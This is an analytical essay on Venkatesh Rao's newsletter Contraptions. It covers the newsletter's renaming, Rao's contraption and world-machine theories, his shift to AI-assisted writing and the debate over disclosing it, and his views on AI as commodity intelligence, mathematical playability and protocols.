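# Contraptions: Venkatesh Rao's renamed newsletter and its later direction on AI

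## Why Ribbonfarm Studio became Contraptions, and what changed

Contraptions is a weekly Substack newsletter by Venkatesh Rao, a writer and consultant who studied aerospace engineering. He writes about technology, politics, history and philosophy, and increasingly about artificial intelligence (AI). Many readers already knew him from Ribbonfarm, a blog he ran from 2007 to 2024. Its archive holds 1,133 posts by Rao and a changing group of guests. Rao's list of better-known posts in *For New Readers* starts with "The Gervais Principle", a theory of office politics based on the television comedy *The Office*.

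The newsletter began in 2015 as Breaking Smart, later became Ribbonfarm Studio, and took its present name in October 2024. Much of it is now about AI, but Rao gave reasons other than a turn towards AI when he made the last change, and the posts of the next few months mostly support his account.

### Three names

Breaking Smart was also the title of a set of essays by Rao on how software was taking over the economy, and the newsletter's early issues built on them. On 9 June 2021, Rao told subscribers in *Upcoming Changes* that the newsletter would get a new name. He was still choosing between Ribbonfarm Studio, Ribbonfarm Projects and Ribbonfarm Serials, and later that month he reported that he had switched to Ribbonfarm Studio. His later accounts give earlier starting dates. In October 2024 he dated Ribbonfarm Studio to 2020–24, and on the newsletter's current About page he dates it to 2019–24.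 He was probably remembering other changes, since he moved the mailing list to Substack in 2019 and began charging for subscriptions in 2020.

The immediate reason for the newsletter's third name was the end of the Ribbonfarm blog. In *Ribbonfarm is Retiring*, published on 10 October 2024, Rao (2024) announced that he would stop posting there on 13 November, his fiftieth birthday. He named no single trigger, but he thought the blogging era was over. In his account, cheap venture capital had paid for free distribution through sites such as Twitter, but interest rates had risen, and writers and readers had withdrawn into private chats and newsletters. If the newsletter had still been called Ribbonfarm Studio after November, it would have been named after an archived blog.

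Later in October Rao added that he wanted a "true name" for the newsletter, one not borrowed from an older project. He found it in his essay "Contraption Theory" of 6 September 2024, which he felt captured what the newsletter had always been about. On the About page he gives a more personal motive, describing the new name as a fiftieth-birthday present to himself and a mostly blank canvas on which to start again. This is the latest of the three accounts, and the same page misdates the newsletter's second name, but the date the blog closed fits it well.

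AI is not among these reasons. The retirement post mentions it only in passing, in a joke about a service entrance for the bots that collect text for AI companies and in a vague plan to train a model on the old posts. The "true name" argument is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rao had already used it in 2021 for the opposite move. He felt then that the newsletter had outgrown its technology theme and belonged under the Ribbonfarm brand, which he called a step-parent three years later.

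### What a contraption is

Rao, in *Contraption Theory*, defines a contraption as a device with a great deal of complexity for the design integrity it has. He expresses this as a ratio:

contraption factor = system complexity ÷ design integrity

His running example is the helicopter. The main rotor would make the body spin in the opposite direction, so a tail rotor holds it still. A blade moving forward through the air produces more lift than one moving back, which would roll the machine over, so a mechanism changes the angle of each blade as it goes round. Every part has a reason, but the reasons are specific to helicopters, so learning why the tail rotor exists teaches little about anything else.

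Design integrity, the denominator of the ratio, is roughly how well the parts fit together as one thing. Rao breaks integration into compression, contingency and choices. Compression comes from theory and repeated refinement, choices come from human taste, and contingency limits both. Most designs leave some slack once they work, which an engineer or a business can use for elegance or profit. Helicopters leave very little. Putting two main rotors on one shaft, turning in opposite directions, makes the machine more compact and symmetrical but the hub much harder to build. The essay's working test is therefore that a thing is a contraption when any gain in integrity requires a larger increase in complexity.

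People put up with this because a good contraption can do something that nothing else can, such as a helicopter's hovering. Rao calls this its "One Weird Trick". Most contraptions, he adds, are bad and don't work at all. He compares the good ones to animals that people can tame but never domesticate. The clock, by contrast, is a domesticated technology, because it kept its function while engineers replaced gears with mains current, then quartz, then a time signal over a network. Helicopters have gained newer parts, but no later technology has absorbed them in the same way. The four-rotor drone comes closest to an exception. Rao gives it the lowest contraption factor in the family, but notes that it cannot be made large enough to carry heavy loads.

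Contraptions do not follow from the general trend of technology, so Rao thinks that they keep history from running along a single track, and that history itself should be something of a contraption. He suggests that a healthy technological history needs a contraption factor of at least 5–15 per cent. He does not derive that figure or say how to measure either half of the ratio, so in practice one can only rank things by feel. That makes the contraption factor more a vocabulary for noticing a certain kind of design than a theory that a counterexample could disprove, which Rao would probably accept, since he calls the theory a contraption too.

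Rao had written that people discover contraptions more than they invent them. In one of the better objections, a reader replied on Contraptions that this was the wrong way round. The reader argued that relativity is a discovery because physicists on any planet would arrive at it, whereas the helicopter with one main rotor suits a particular range of sizes and engine powers. A builder with more power to spare can use four rotors and skip the tail. The objection seems right about the word "discovered", but it weakens the rest of Rao's argument less, because he needs only to show that physics leaves the designer little choice at a given size and power.

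### Politics as a contraption

Rao had tried the approach on politics a week earlier in *The Societal Machine*, published on 31 August 2024. It does not use the word "contraption", but in the renaming post he presented it as a contraption theory of political systems.

The model separates the masses from five kinds of actor who shape their habits: autocrats, bureaucrats, elected representatives, oligarchs and intellectuals. Under what Rao calls mutualism, ordinary people control their own habits, which makes them hard to predict and therefore hard to govern. Mutualism can collapse into individualism, where oligarchs steer people through economic incentives, or into collectivism, where intellectuals steer them through ideology. Rao thinks that people prefer mutualism and that nothing else really constrains the state, so the state has a motive to break it up and is largely indifferent to what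 replaces it.

The five actors also influence one another. Oligarchs can capture the state and the intellectuals, and the state can capture the intellectuals. Intellectuals can't capture anyone, but they can start revolutions. So in peaceful periods the system drifts towards markets and isolated individuals, until it runs down and a revolution restarts it from a different position with the same parts. Rao admits that it is a poor machine by engineering standards. He expects only technology to change it, because he thinks computing adds variety to people's surroundings faster than it adds sameness, and variety favours mutualism. He offers no data for this claim, which is the most testable one in the essay.

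It fits the theory only in part. The system is complicated and resists tidying, but Rao never says what its One Weird Trick is. *Between Mandala and Machine*, a later essay he wrote in Thailand in November 2024, comes nearer to an answer. It contrasts machine-like politics with the mandala, a Southeast Asian order of personal loyalties around powerful people and families. Rao suspects that only the machine can keep producing new knowledge. He also claims that the Soviet Union and Lyndon Johnson's Great Society collapsed sooner than other systems because they forced the contraption factor too low. He picked both cases after the fact, and he does not compare them with looser systems that also collapsed. He had also changed his terms since September, when he distinguished contraptions from Rube Goldberg machines, the comically elaborate devices whose complexity serves no purpose. By November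 he was saying that any workable society would have to be a Rube Goldberg machine.

### The book club and the world machines

The first change Rao pointed out was in style. In December 2024, he told readers in *Engineers and the New Technocracy* (Rao, 2024) that he was deliberately bringing engineering examples and metaphors into essays on culture and politics, and that he no longer wanted to translate his ideas for people who thought of themselves as non-technical. He still published about one essay a week, with a break or two each year. He later added Sloptraptions, an opt-in section for AI-assisted writing, and removed the paywall.

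The larger addition was a book club, which began in January 2025 and now supplies much of the newsletter's historical material. Rao sets a theme for each year and a book for most months, as listed in *Contraptions Book Club*. The 2025 theme was the making of modernity between 1200 and 1600, and members read books including Elizabeth Eisenstein's on the printing press, Montaigne's essays, a history of the Majapahit empire in Indonesia and Thomas More's *Utopia*. At the end of that year, Rao described modernity in *The Modernity Machine III* as a civilisation-sized contraption that turned the variety of the medieval world into an order whose parts could work together. The 2026 theme is divergence, covering 1600 to 2000, and the reading list runs from Voltaire's *Candide* to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

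Both themes rest on the idea of a world machine. *The Divergence Machine* (Rao, 2026) uses the term for a contraption that embodies how the whole world works during some period. In Rao's scheme, a world machine takes about 400 years to build, runs for another 400, and then declines over one or two centuries. The modernity machine was complete by 1600 and ran until about 2000, pulling different societies towards a common, largely European standard. The divergence machine took shape at its margins, has been fully running for only about 25 years, and produces variety without any common destination.

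In March 2026, in *The World Machines Project*, Rao invited book club members who had written at least one essay using the idea to join a collaborative book, which he would lead for the time being. He said he distrusts cyclical theories of history and means the framework as a shared language, and in January he had told readers not to take the numbers too seriously. The project's website goes further. Its page *What is a World Machine?* makes the thousand-year life cycle a guiding hypothesis and anticipates long-term forecasts that are "oracular rather than predictive". It is hard to see what could count against the hypothesis, because Rao allows the life cycle to stretch to 100,000 years for the Paleolithic and suggests that the next machine might last only 300. The book club can't test it either, because he chooses the books to help build the picture.

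AI comes late in this scheme. In January 2026, Rao had not yet named the machine now under construction and said only that AI would probably shape it. By March he was calling it the Liveness Machine and dating its start to generative AI. The club takes up the Liveness Machine in 2027.

### Counting the turn to AI

Seven of the twelve posts that Rao published from 5 September to 16 November 2026 mention AI in the title or subtitle. "Cognitive Mercantilism", for instance, compares panic about AI with the anxieties of early capitalism, and in the subtitle of "EA Safety" Rao mocks effective altruism for promising to solve AI safety.

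Four terms recur in these posts. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and work with language. An agent is a language model set up to take actions towards a goal, such as running programs. In *Ribbonfarm Resurrected*, Rao describes rebuilding his old blog with an agent called Claude Code. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members have made risks from AI a priority. The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, organisations and campaigners who want to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including humans losing control of it.

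None of the first twelve posts after the renaming, from "Can Machines Slip on Banana Peels?" in October 2024 to "Monsters and Mediocrity" in January 2025, has AI in its title. This count leaves out the standing page for the book club. The titles come from an index that omits subtitles, and all seven mentions of AI in the autumn of 2026 are in subtitles, so counting titles alone gives zero for both periods. A fairer baseline is the front page from July 2024, when Rao's newsletter was still called *Ribbonfarm Studio*, which listed twelve posts with their subtitles.

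| Twelve posts from | AI in the title | AI in the title or subtitle |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2024, as Ribbonfarm Studio | 0 | 0 |
| October 2024–January 2025, first after the renaming | 0 | not counted |
| 5 September–16 November 2026 | 0 | 7 |

Rao did turn towards AI as an announced subject between mid-2024 and late 2026, but the renaming probably did not cause this. He published "A Map for AI Town Planners" in January 2024, nine months before he changed the name, and a clear run of titles about language models started only in the spring of 2025, with "LLMs as Index Funds" and then "Prompting is Managing".

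Counting titles also misses what the posts say about AI. In "Between Mandala and Machine", one of the first twelve, Rao predicts that AI will be present throughout future society and sketches a role for protocols, the shared rules that let people or machines coordinate without a manager. The count doesn't show how Rao wrote the posts either. "The Curiously Playable Universe", of 5 September 2026, was the first he published under his present policy of using AI at every stage, but its title is among the five that do not mention AI.

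## Writing with AI, and whether readers should be told

Rao began regularly writing essays with AI in the spring of 2025. He told readers which ones for about a year and a half, then stopped in September 2026. Almost from the start, he had expected to drop the labels eventually. His reasons for doing so are fairly convincing for light essays on subjects he knows, but much weaker for ambitious essays outside his expertise, the kind he most wants AI to help him write.

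### From labelled experiments to AI-native posts

In *Terms of Centaur Service*, Rao (2025) described his first few weeks of writing as a "centaur", by which he means a person and an AI working as one writer. His posting rate had tripled and three in four posts were AI-assisted, so he was still writing unassisted posts at about three-quarters of his old rate. An assisted essay took him an hour or two, against seven to ten hours for an unassisted one of similar length. He reported that the high-level thinking took about as much effort either way, and that he saved time by automating most of the drafting. He cared more about enjoying himself than about saving time. He reread one piece of AI-assisted fiction twice, whereas he is usually sick of an unassisted piece by the time he publishes it.

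Rao put the assisted essays in Sloptraptions, an opt-in section that readers could leave if they wanted only his hand-written work. He usually shared his prompts or methods. *Prompting is Managing* (Rao, 2025), for example, ends with a "recipe" that ChatGPT wrote at his request. According to the recipe, ChatGPT skimmed and summarised a study, worked out a criticism of it with Rao, drafted an outline for him to refine, and then wrote the prose.

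Even in 2025, Rao thought the separation would not last. He compared it to the old habit of separating online life from real life, and argued that AI was already shaping the research and brainstorming behind text that people typed themselves. An earlier version of his About page, which survives in Newsletterly's *Contraptions*, described the newsletter as roughly half hand-written and half AI-assisted. The labelled AI-assisted posts came in bursts. Rao's index of Sloptraptions lists none between 10 January and 15 May 2026, then eight by the end of August.

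AI's part in the essays also grew. In December 2025 Rao said "Configurancy" was the first post he could not have written in any form without AI. ChatGPT contributed knowledge and ideas, and even helped name the central concept, though Rao considers such naming his own signature move.

"The Curiously Playable Universe", published on 5 September 2026, ended the experiment. Rao calls it his first "production" AI-assisted post. The newsletter has been AI-native since then, meaning he uses AI at every stage, from finding ideas to writing the text. He asks readers to assume some AI involvement in everything. Fully hand-written posts are now the exception, and he doesn't mark those either.

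He made the change during a public quarrel about AI writing. The day before, Mallazzo (2026) had recounted an intense two weeks of it in *The Thinking is All That's Left*. The publisher Tim O'Reilly had defended writing with AI, and the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had used it for an op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal*, whose editors backed him. Max Spero, founder of the AI-detection company Pangram, had pleaded against letting AI text take over the internet.

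### Two explanations for ending the paywall

Rao stopped charging for access in December 2025, while he was still labelling his AI-assisted essays. In *Revenge of the Dilettantes* (Rao, 2025), he announced that all new posts would be free, that he would gradually unlock the archive, and that payment would buy only the right to comment. His main reason was that AI would heavily shape all his future creative work, much of which would not fit on Substack, though he also had some complaints about the platform. He had just used AI to build a website for an art project, and was turning an archive of 150,000 tweets into an online book. The newsletter would increasingly report on projects like these.

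On the current About page, Rao says that dropping the paywall had "nothing to do with AI". He disliked where paywall culture was heading and did not want to force his writing to suit a paywall.

The accounts overlap a little, since in December he was already criticising paywall culture for enclosing a commons. He may also have meant the later denial to answer a narrower suspicion, that he stopped charging because AI-assisted essays are worth less. Taken literally, though, the denial contradicts what he wrote in December. The December account is better evidence, because he gave it when he announced the decision and said explicitly which reason mattered most.

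### What readers are owed

Rao labeled his AI-assisted writing to help other people experiment and to help readers get used to a new medium. Some readers took the labels as an admission of poorer quality, and others praised them as ethical disclosure. Rao rejects both readings. He considers the labels a courtesy that readers no longer need, because they have now seen enough AI-assisted text. He thinks keeping the labels would imply that using AI is shameful. He stands behind a text in the same way however he produced it, and nobody expects writers to declare a spellchecker or a Google search. Readers who are still in doubt can run a post through Pangram's detector.

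His larger worry was that unlabelled text could harm future language models, which can deteriorate if developers train them on too much AI output, a problem known as model collapse. He now thinks developers are increasingly able to detect such text and allow for it.

Rao openly acknowledges that AI tones down his personal habits, such as two-by-two diagrams, caricatured types and invented terms, and dilutes the ironic distance he attributes to his generation. He doesn't try to restore his former voice, except in a bot trained on his older writing. He leaves in most of the phrases typical of current models, though he insists on longer paragraphs than they tend to produce. Readers who know those phrases can treat them as an unofficial sign of AI use, but the phrases change with each new model. AI also lets him build larger theories and enter subjects he would otherwise have had to avoid. He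 says this was always the part of his writing he cared about, so he considers the change "pure upside".

A month before the new policy, Erich Grunewald (2026) argued the opposite in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*. He is happy to use AI for searching, data analysis, brainstorming, comments on drafts and line edits that a person accepts one by one, but he objects to letting it write the text. In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, he bases the duty to label AI text on an implicit contract. Readers give their attention, and in return they can expect that the writer has thought the text through and that it reflects the writer's own beliefs. He quotes Clara Collier, an editor at the magazine *Asterisk*, who says anybody can ask a chatbot directly. If she published generated text, she would want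 readers to know before they read it.

Grunewald doesn't discuss general notices like Rao's, but such a notice would meet part of his complaint. It is public and blunt, so nobody who has read it can fairly accuse Rao of passing off AI text as his own. But people often come to a newsletter post from an email or a shared link, without visiting the About page. Even those who have read the notice can't tell whether ChatGPT polished the sentences of a given essay or supplied its main idea, as it partly did for "Configurancy". A detector won't help them much, because it analyzes wording and not the origin of ideas, and as Rao points out, even hand-typed text can have AI-influenced thinking behind it. A bare "AI-assisted" label would help little more. Readers would need something like the old recipes to learn what the AI contributed to each essay.

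"Prompting is Managing" shows how useful a recipe could be. After publishing it, Rao learned that the researchers he was criticising had put "AI traps" in their paper to interfere with summaries by language models. He added a note defending his conclusions but telling readers to make up their own minds. Readers already knew from the recipe that the criticism had begun with ChatGPT's quick summary of the paper. Under the present policy, they would have known this only if he chose to tell them.

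Rao would probably reply that he was never a careful writer and that AI is now about as trustworthy as he is. AI may make about as many mistakes as Rao does, but Grunewald is also concerned about how easy they are to notice. He asked Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's language model, for a short paragraph on the smuggling of AI chips, a subject he knows well, and found eight problems in its six sentences. He objected, for instance, to the suggestion that chips are easy to smuggle because they are compact. He says smugglers usually move whole servers and ship them openly under a false description. He doubts that he would have caught most of the problems in a field he knew less about, but thinks that writing the paragraph himself would have forced him to notice where he was confused.

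This is one paragraph generated from a one-line prompt and marked by a critic of AI writing, without a human paragraph for comparison, so it can't show that AI makes more mistakes than people do. It is still a serious problem for Rao, because he says AI lets him go deeper into details he "can't properly comprehend". He is least able to check AI's output on those details, so his promise to stand behind the text is least reliable there.

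Rao and Grunewald both expect readers to think less of work labelled as AI-assisted. Rao suspected in 2025 that people would have given him more credit for "LLMs as Index Funds", his first modest AI-assisted hit, if he had hidden ChatGPT's part in it. Grunewald thinks people will skip essays with an AI label, and that they will be right to. So they disagree mainly about whether this reaction is a prejudice or a sensible use of information. Neither cites an experiment on how labels change readers' judgements, and without one it is hard to say how much Rao's readers lose.

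The evidence of how those readers reacted is anecdotal. One commenter on "Prompting is Managing" did not notice or mind that it was AI-generated, but had felt differently about earlier AI-generated posts. Deric Bownds (2025) reposted the essay on his blog and credited it to Rao "in collaboration with" ChatGPT. In *AI as the beginning of new coevolutionary domains*, Bownds (2026) shared one of the unlabelled posts and introduced it only as Rao's recent essay. He found it worthwhile but frustrating, with too many metaphors and unexplained acronyms, and had three chatbots condense it, as Rao had recommended to overloaded readers in 2025. The change in how Bownds gave credit is what one would expect if readers had been learning of the AI's role from the labels, though this is only one reader and two posts.

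### Whether AI use weakens thinking

Critics also worry about what AI does to the writer. Grunewald considers writing a large part of thinking because putting an argument into sentences exposes the gaps in it. John Warner (2026), in *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing*, objects even to using ChatGPT for brainstorming or a first draft. The Buddhist monk Bhikkhu Sujato, whom Tweney quotes, asks why anyone should listen to people willing to hand over their thinking to a machine. By contrast, Entis (2026) argues in *In Defense of AI Writing* that having something to say and being able to write it well are different abilities. Her example is Mike Taylor, a consultant who restructures and revises his posts but leaves most of the drafting to AI. One of these posts became one of his most popular, which shows that he can reach readers this way but not how it affects his thinking.

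Tweney mentions a 2025 paper by Michael Gerlich, which found weaker critical thinking in students who used AI more. That correlation could also arise because weaker students rely on AI more. "Your Brain on ChatGPT", a June 2025 preprint by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), partly avoids this problem because the researchers decided which tools people could use.

The researchers divided 54 participants into three groups, according to a blogger's summary also titled *Your brain on ChatGPT*. One group could use ChatGPT, one could use only a search engine, and one had no tools. Rao writes that students wrote three 20-minute essays while wearing caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity. The groups later swapped methods. According to *Your Brain on ChatGPT with Nataliya Kosmyna*, a StarTalk podcast episode with one of the researchers, the main result was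 that the ChatGPT group had the least functional connectivity, or coordination of activity between different parts of the brain. ChatGPT users' essays were also similar to one another. The blog post *Don’t Outsource Your Thinking to ChatGPT* adds that these users were less able to quote from their essays, felt less ownership of them, and did worse on a subsequent essay.

In "Prompting is Managing", Rao accepts these data but disputes what they mean. He argues that people who prompt a language model are supervising it, as a professor supervises graduate students or an editor supervises freelancers. A supervisor's attention comes in bursts, so quieter brain activity need not be a sign of decline, and similar essays may reflect a house style. His principle is that, for current text generators, the mental effects of prompting are empirically indistinguishable from those of supervising a junior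 person. In his view, the students did badly because nobody had taught them to manage, and he would train them to delegate, check the work and handle exceptions. He does see a danger in everyone's prose drifting towards the same average, but he considers it a strategic problem rather than a neurological one.

"Empirically indistinguishable" is far too strong. Rao cites surveys and business writing in which people describe working with AI in managerial terms, including a 2022 survey in which 60 per cent of employees treated AI as a co-worker. ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year, and the way people describe a job does not show what it does to their brains. He suggests a better experiment, comparing trained editors, novice prompters and people writing alone, but it has no group supervising a human junior, so it could test whether training helps but not whether the principle is true.

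His narrower criticism is sound. The MIT groups averaged only 18 people, the essays were short, and less brain activity during a task is not the same as a lasting loss of ability. *Don’t Outsource Your Thinking to ChatGPT* reports a similar objection from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that the study overgeneralises from people who let the model do all the work. Rao does not mention the poorer subsequent essay, which is the result that fits his account least well. Calm supervision could explain lower brain activity during the first essays, but not why people then wrote a worse one. He could still blame poor supervision, but that would mean using AI badly is harmful after all.

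By October 2026 Rao had switched from a comparison with managers to one with vehicles. In the subtitle of "On Learning to Ride Your Brain", he calls the brain a bicycle, AI a motorcycle and an ordinary computer power tools. Steve Jobs used to call the computer a bicycle for the mind, but in Rao's version the bicycle is the brain itself, and its owner has to learn to ride it. This comparison accommodates the MIT researchers' worry better than the one with managers did, because a motorcyclist goes further than a cyclist but gets less exercise. That trade-off may suit Rao, who had been writing for about two decades before he started using AI. It suits students less, since teachers set essays largely for the mental exercise.

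## What Rao says AI is, and the part given to protocols

In *A Camera, Not an Engine* (December 2023), Rao compared generative AI to the Webb space telescope, as an instrument that shows people what is already in a very large pile of data. On this view, intelligence is a property of the data, and a model can be little or no smarter than its training data.

In *LLMs as Index Funds* (April 2025), Rao compared language models to index funds, which buy a slice of the whole market and earn roughly the average return. A model similarly tracks average language, he argued, so its prose is fluent and safe but "incapable of charting new ground". He expected original language to move into private chats and memos, because models soon absorb whatever appears in public. His precedent was American baby names, which he said broadcast media made more uniform and the internet made more varied. Only 7 per cent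 of babies got a top-ten name in 2020, against nearly a third a century earlier. But these figures can't show that broadcasting made names more uniform, because commercial radio had barely begun in 1920.

### Commodity intelligence

By May 2026 Rao thought the index fund comparison had been too generous to the models, because the companies in an index fund still differ a good deal from one another. In *Commodity Intelligence*, he writes that most of the knowledge in a language model is more like coal, gold or potatoes, which come in different grades but where one batch will do about as well as another.

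Rao came to this view through his work on vgr_zirp, a bot that poses as his digital twin. When someone asks it a question, software searches his older writing for relevant passages and gives them to Claude Sonnet, a general-purpose model, which uses them to write a reply. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The problem was that the bot could discuss everything, and it engaged deeply with subjects that Rao knows nothing about and, more importantly, doesn't care about. To make it more interesting and more like himself, he had to add filters modelled on his own ignorance, indifference and blind spots. He is less particular about his new essays, and on the Contraptions About page he accepts an "index-fund voice" for them as long as he has something interesting to say.

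Rao explains the bot's blandness with a theory of how ideas age, which he first sketched in January 2023 and named after three writers. A new idea first reaches a few people and may unhinge them, as it does the scientists in Benjamín Labatut's books. A larger and better prepared group then explores the idea, which still unsettles them, as in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. Eventually it becomes a banal part of everyone's world, as in J. G. Ballard's novels. Rao thinks models are reliable on knowledge that has reached the last stage and fragile on knowledge still at the first.

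Commodity knowledge can still be difficult. Few people can make full use of classical mechanics, but its textbooks all teach much the same thing. Rao applies this idea to OpenAI's proof for a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed around 1946. He says the proof may have been beyond human mathematicians, but that they had spent 80 years making the problem familiar.

Rao gets from commodity knowledge to commodity intelligence by adding that models do worse outside their training data, go out of date after training ends, and suffer model collapse if developers train them only on their own output. He sees these weaknesses as signs that nothing magical is going on. He also says that human intelligence shares them, which weakens his argument, because these weaknesses then can't distinguish commodity intelligence from any other kind.

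The "category error" in the essay's subtitle is confusing two meanings of "general". One is "generally available", as in the general knowledge that school quizzes test. The other is universal, close to divine omniscience. Rao argues that today's models are general only in the first sense, and that people move from the first to the second out of religious longing, or because companies need a story to justify trillion-dollar investments. His example is the bot, which he says Claude's broad knowledge made duller, whereas a general intelligence in the second sense could only have made it a better version of him.

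A third meaning, range of competence, matters most in this dispute. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition without being omniscient, and quiz knowledge alone would not be enough. Rao's distinction therefore counters people who talk about AI as a god, but it does not refute the main claim about AGI.

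The bot doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic trains Claude to be a helpful assistant, so it tends to engage with any subject unless someone restrains it, much as a well-read actor playing an ignorant man has to hold back what he knows. The bot does show that broad knowledge doesn't give a model a particular person's taste.

### Mitochondria and mercantilists

In *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, Rao (2026) turns from what models know to AI's place in human culture, comparing AI to a cell's nucleus and humans to its mitochondria. Eukaryotes are organisms, such as plants and animals, whose cells have a nucleus. Their ancestors emerged about two billion years ago, over a long transition in which a simple cell formed a permanent partnership with a bacterium. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. A nucleus also formed around the genetic material, though it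 is uncertain when. Rao offers the comparison as a way of seeing, without a moral verdict, and says it points to possible futures. He suspects that some future of this kind is unavoidable but doesn't argue for that in the essay.

Rao complains that people ask whether AI will be good or bad before working out what it is. He compares the words "general" and "super" to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once used to keep the Earth at the centre of their system. He thinks those words rest on a picture of AI as an artificial brain in a box, which is older than the internet. But developers made language models from the books, forums, code and jokes that people had put online. AI therefore developed within human culture, where people and AI systems now change one another's behaviour.

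This is a useful correction to the idea of AI as an alien arrival. We can infer little from it about how capable AI can become, since a system built from human writing might still outdo every human writer. Comparing AI to a nucleus also fits poorly with comparing it to a camera. A photographer decides where to point a camera, but a nucleus holds most of the cell's genes and regulates much of what the cell does. Over evolutionary time, mitochondria lost most of their own genes, many of them to the nucleus. If Rao means the nucleus comparison seriously, he is giving AI much more control than the word "commodity" suggests.

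Rao's *Cognitive Mercantilism* (2026) was the most popular post of the autumn, with 935 likes on his front page against 314 for the runner-up. He draws on *The Relentless Revolution*, Joyce Appleby's history of capitalism. In her account, mercantilists thought wealth was a fixed stock of land and bullion, so one nation's gain had to be another's loss. They also distrusted ordinary people, barely noticed them as customers, and couldn't imagine what most of them would do besides farm. Rao finds all four beliefs in today's panic about AI, with intelligence in place of wealth. For example, companies and governments hoard clever people like gold, and elites fear what the public will do with powerful tools.

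Rao answers with the history of farming, which once occupied about 80 per cent of people and now occupies a tiny minority in rich countries. The rest did not become useless. Rao himself has little skill at growing plants, yet he has a wider choice of food than any early modern peasant. He thinks most people could similarly stop being significant producers of intelligence and become significant consumers of it.

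This gives readers a reason to welcome commodity intelligence, which the earlier essays mostly did not do. But the argument is weak on income. The Britons Appleby describes paid for their tea, sugar and Indian cottons partly by working more, from about 250 days a year to about 300. People who left farming could sell other kinds of labour because no machine could do all the other jobs. Once people no longer produce intelligence, their ability to pay for it depends on what work AI leaves them, which in turn depends on how general AI's abilities become.

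### How general is AI?

Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, takes the opposing view that current technology is on track for AGI, with all the risks people associate with it, but he also thinks there is an AI bubble and warns against taking the laboratories' claims at face value. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic warned investors it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The warning is in the company's amended S-1, the document a company files before offering shares to the American public. Companies use these filings to list possible events, so this is weaker evidence than a measurement.

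The research group Epoch AI measures progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. The best models' scores have kept rising, which supports the claim that competence across many kinds of task is real and growing. The rise is weaker evidence against Rao's commodity claim, because benchmark questions usually have known answers and many test settled knowledge.

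The Erdős problem is a harder test of that claim. It had been open for 80 years when OpenAI produced its proof, so the answer can't have been in the training data. Rao replies that the AI could still draw on everything mathematicians had learned about the problem in that time.

Rao explained this more fully in September in *The Curiously Playable Universe* (Rao, 2026), which argues that mathematicians spent more than a century making their subject "playable", meaning more like a game. His main example is Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean has positions, moves, a library of earlier results and a verifier that accepts or rejects each proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained in Lean by proving or disproving millions of problems, and it solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Rao suggests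 that a good part of the achievement belongs to the people who made mathematics playable.

Rao had made a similar point about agents in June, in *A Camera, Not an Engine II*. He says they have mostly worked in playable domains, where mistakes come more from poor calculation than from missing information. In more open domains, he says, an agent has to keep learning from feedback or it will cause harm it doesn't notice.

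The Erdős proof fits the idea of playability well, but it is a poor example of a commodity. Buyers can get a commodity from many suppliers, and for 80 years nobody could supply this proof, though its ingredients may have been common knowledge among mathematicians. The proof also refutes, at least in mathematics, Rao's 2025 claim that models can't chart new ground. AlphaProof's training is a problem for the camera metaphor too, because the verifier's verdicts gave the model information that was not in any human archive. Rao could save the metaphor by counting those verdicts as more data, but then human writing would no longer limit what a model can learn.

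Rao's account holds up better where no program can simply mark a text right or wrong, as Lean does with a proof. Grunewald needed knowledge of chip smuggling to find the eight problems in Claude Fable 5's short paragraph on it, and Rao himself had to notice that his bot had become dull.

These two cases are too small to show a fixed barrier. Together with the index and the mathematics, they suggest that AI's competence is broad and growing, but strongest where answers are easy to check. Playability describes this better than commodity intelligence does. It also leaves the question of AGI open, since nobody yet knows how much of the world people, or AI systems, can turn into a game board.

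### What protocols add

Rao's writing on AI connects with his long-running interest in protocols, because making a subject playable usually means agreeing on rules. The rules for giving way at a roundabout, for example, are a simple protocol that coordinates drivers without a manager.

Rao has done much of this work outside the newsletter. In 2023 he began directing Summer of Protocols, a research programme with funding from the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain. He links to the programme's magazine, *Protocolized*, in "Our Eukaryotic Moment" when he calls AI "crooked timber", like the humans whose culture went into it. The subtitle of "Many Act 2 Games are Afoot", an update from May 2026, lists the Protocol Institute first among current projects.

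"Commodity Intelligence" gives protocols a specific place inside AI systems. Rao says some knowledge moves past the commodity stage and becomes a utility. In an agent, this knowledge is generally in the tools the model uses. For instance, an agent that needs to multiply two large numbers can call a calculator program, which follows fixed steps and needs no judgement. Rao says one sign of the difference between the tools and the model is that the tools run on ordinary processors, while the model needs specialised chips called GPUs.

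Rao took the combination of AI and protocols further in "Beyond Szabo Scaling", published on 11 September 2025. Its subtitle refers to the "miniaturization and orchestration of human capabilities with AI and protocols". Nick Szabo, the computer scientist known for the idea of smart contracts, argued in 2017 that blockchains let more strangers cooperate because automated rules replace some of the work of accountants, lawyers and officials. Rao's subtitle probably means that AI makes human skills small and cheap enough to use almost anywhere, and protocols let many of these skills work together.

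AlphaProof is a good example of AI and fixed rules working together. Lean's checker applies the same public rules to every proof, so mathematicians don't have to rely on Google DeepMind's assurance that an accepted proof is valid. They still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the problem they care about, which the checker can't verify.

"New Nature", from January 2026, is about "can't-be-evil" futures. Blockchain developers had used the phrase for years, as a play on Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". A company can go back on a promise to behave well, so these developers want systems whose rules leave the operator no way to cheat. Such rules would bind people somewhat as physical laws do, which is presumably why Rao chose the title.

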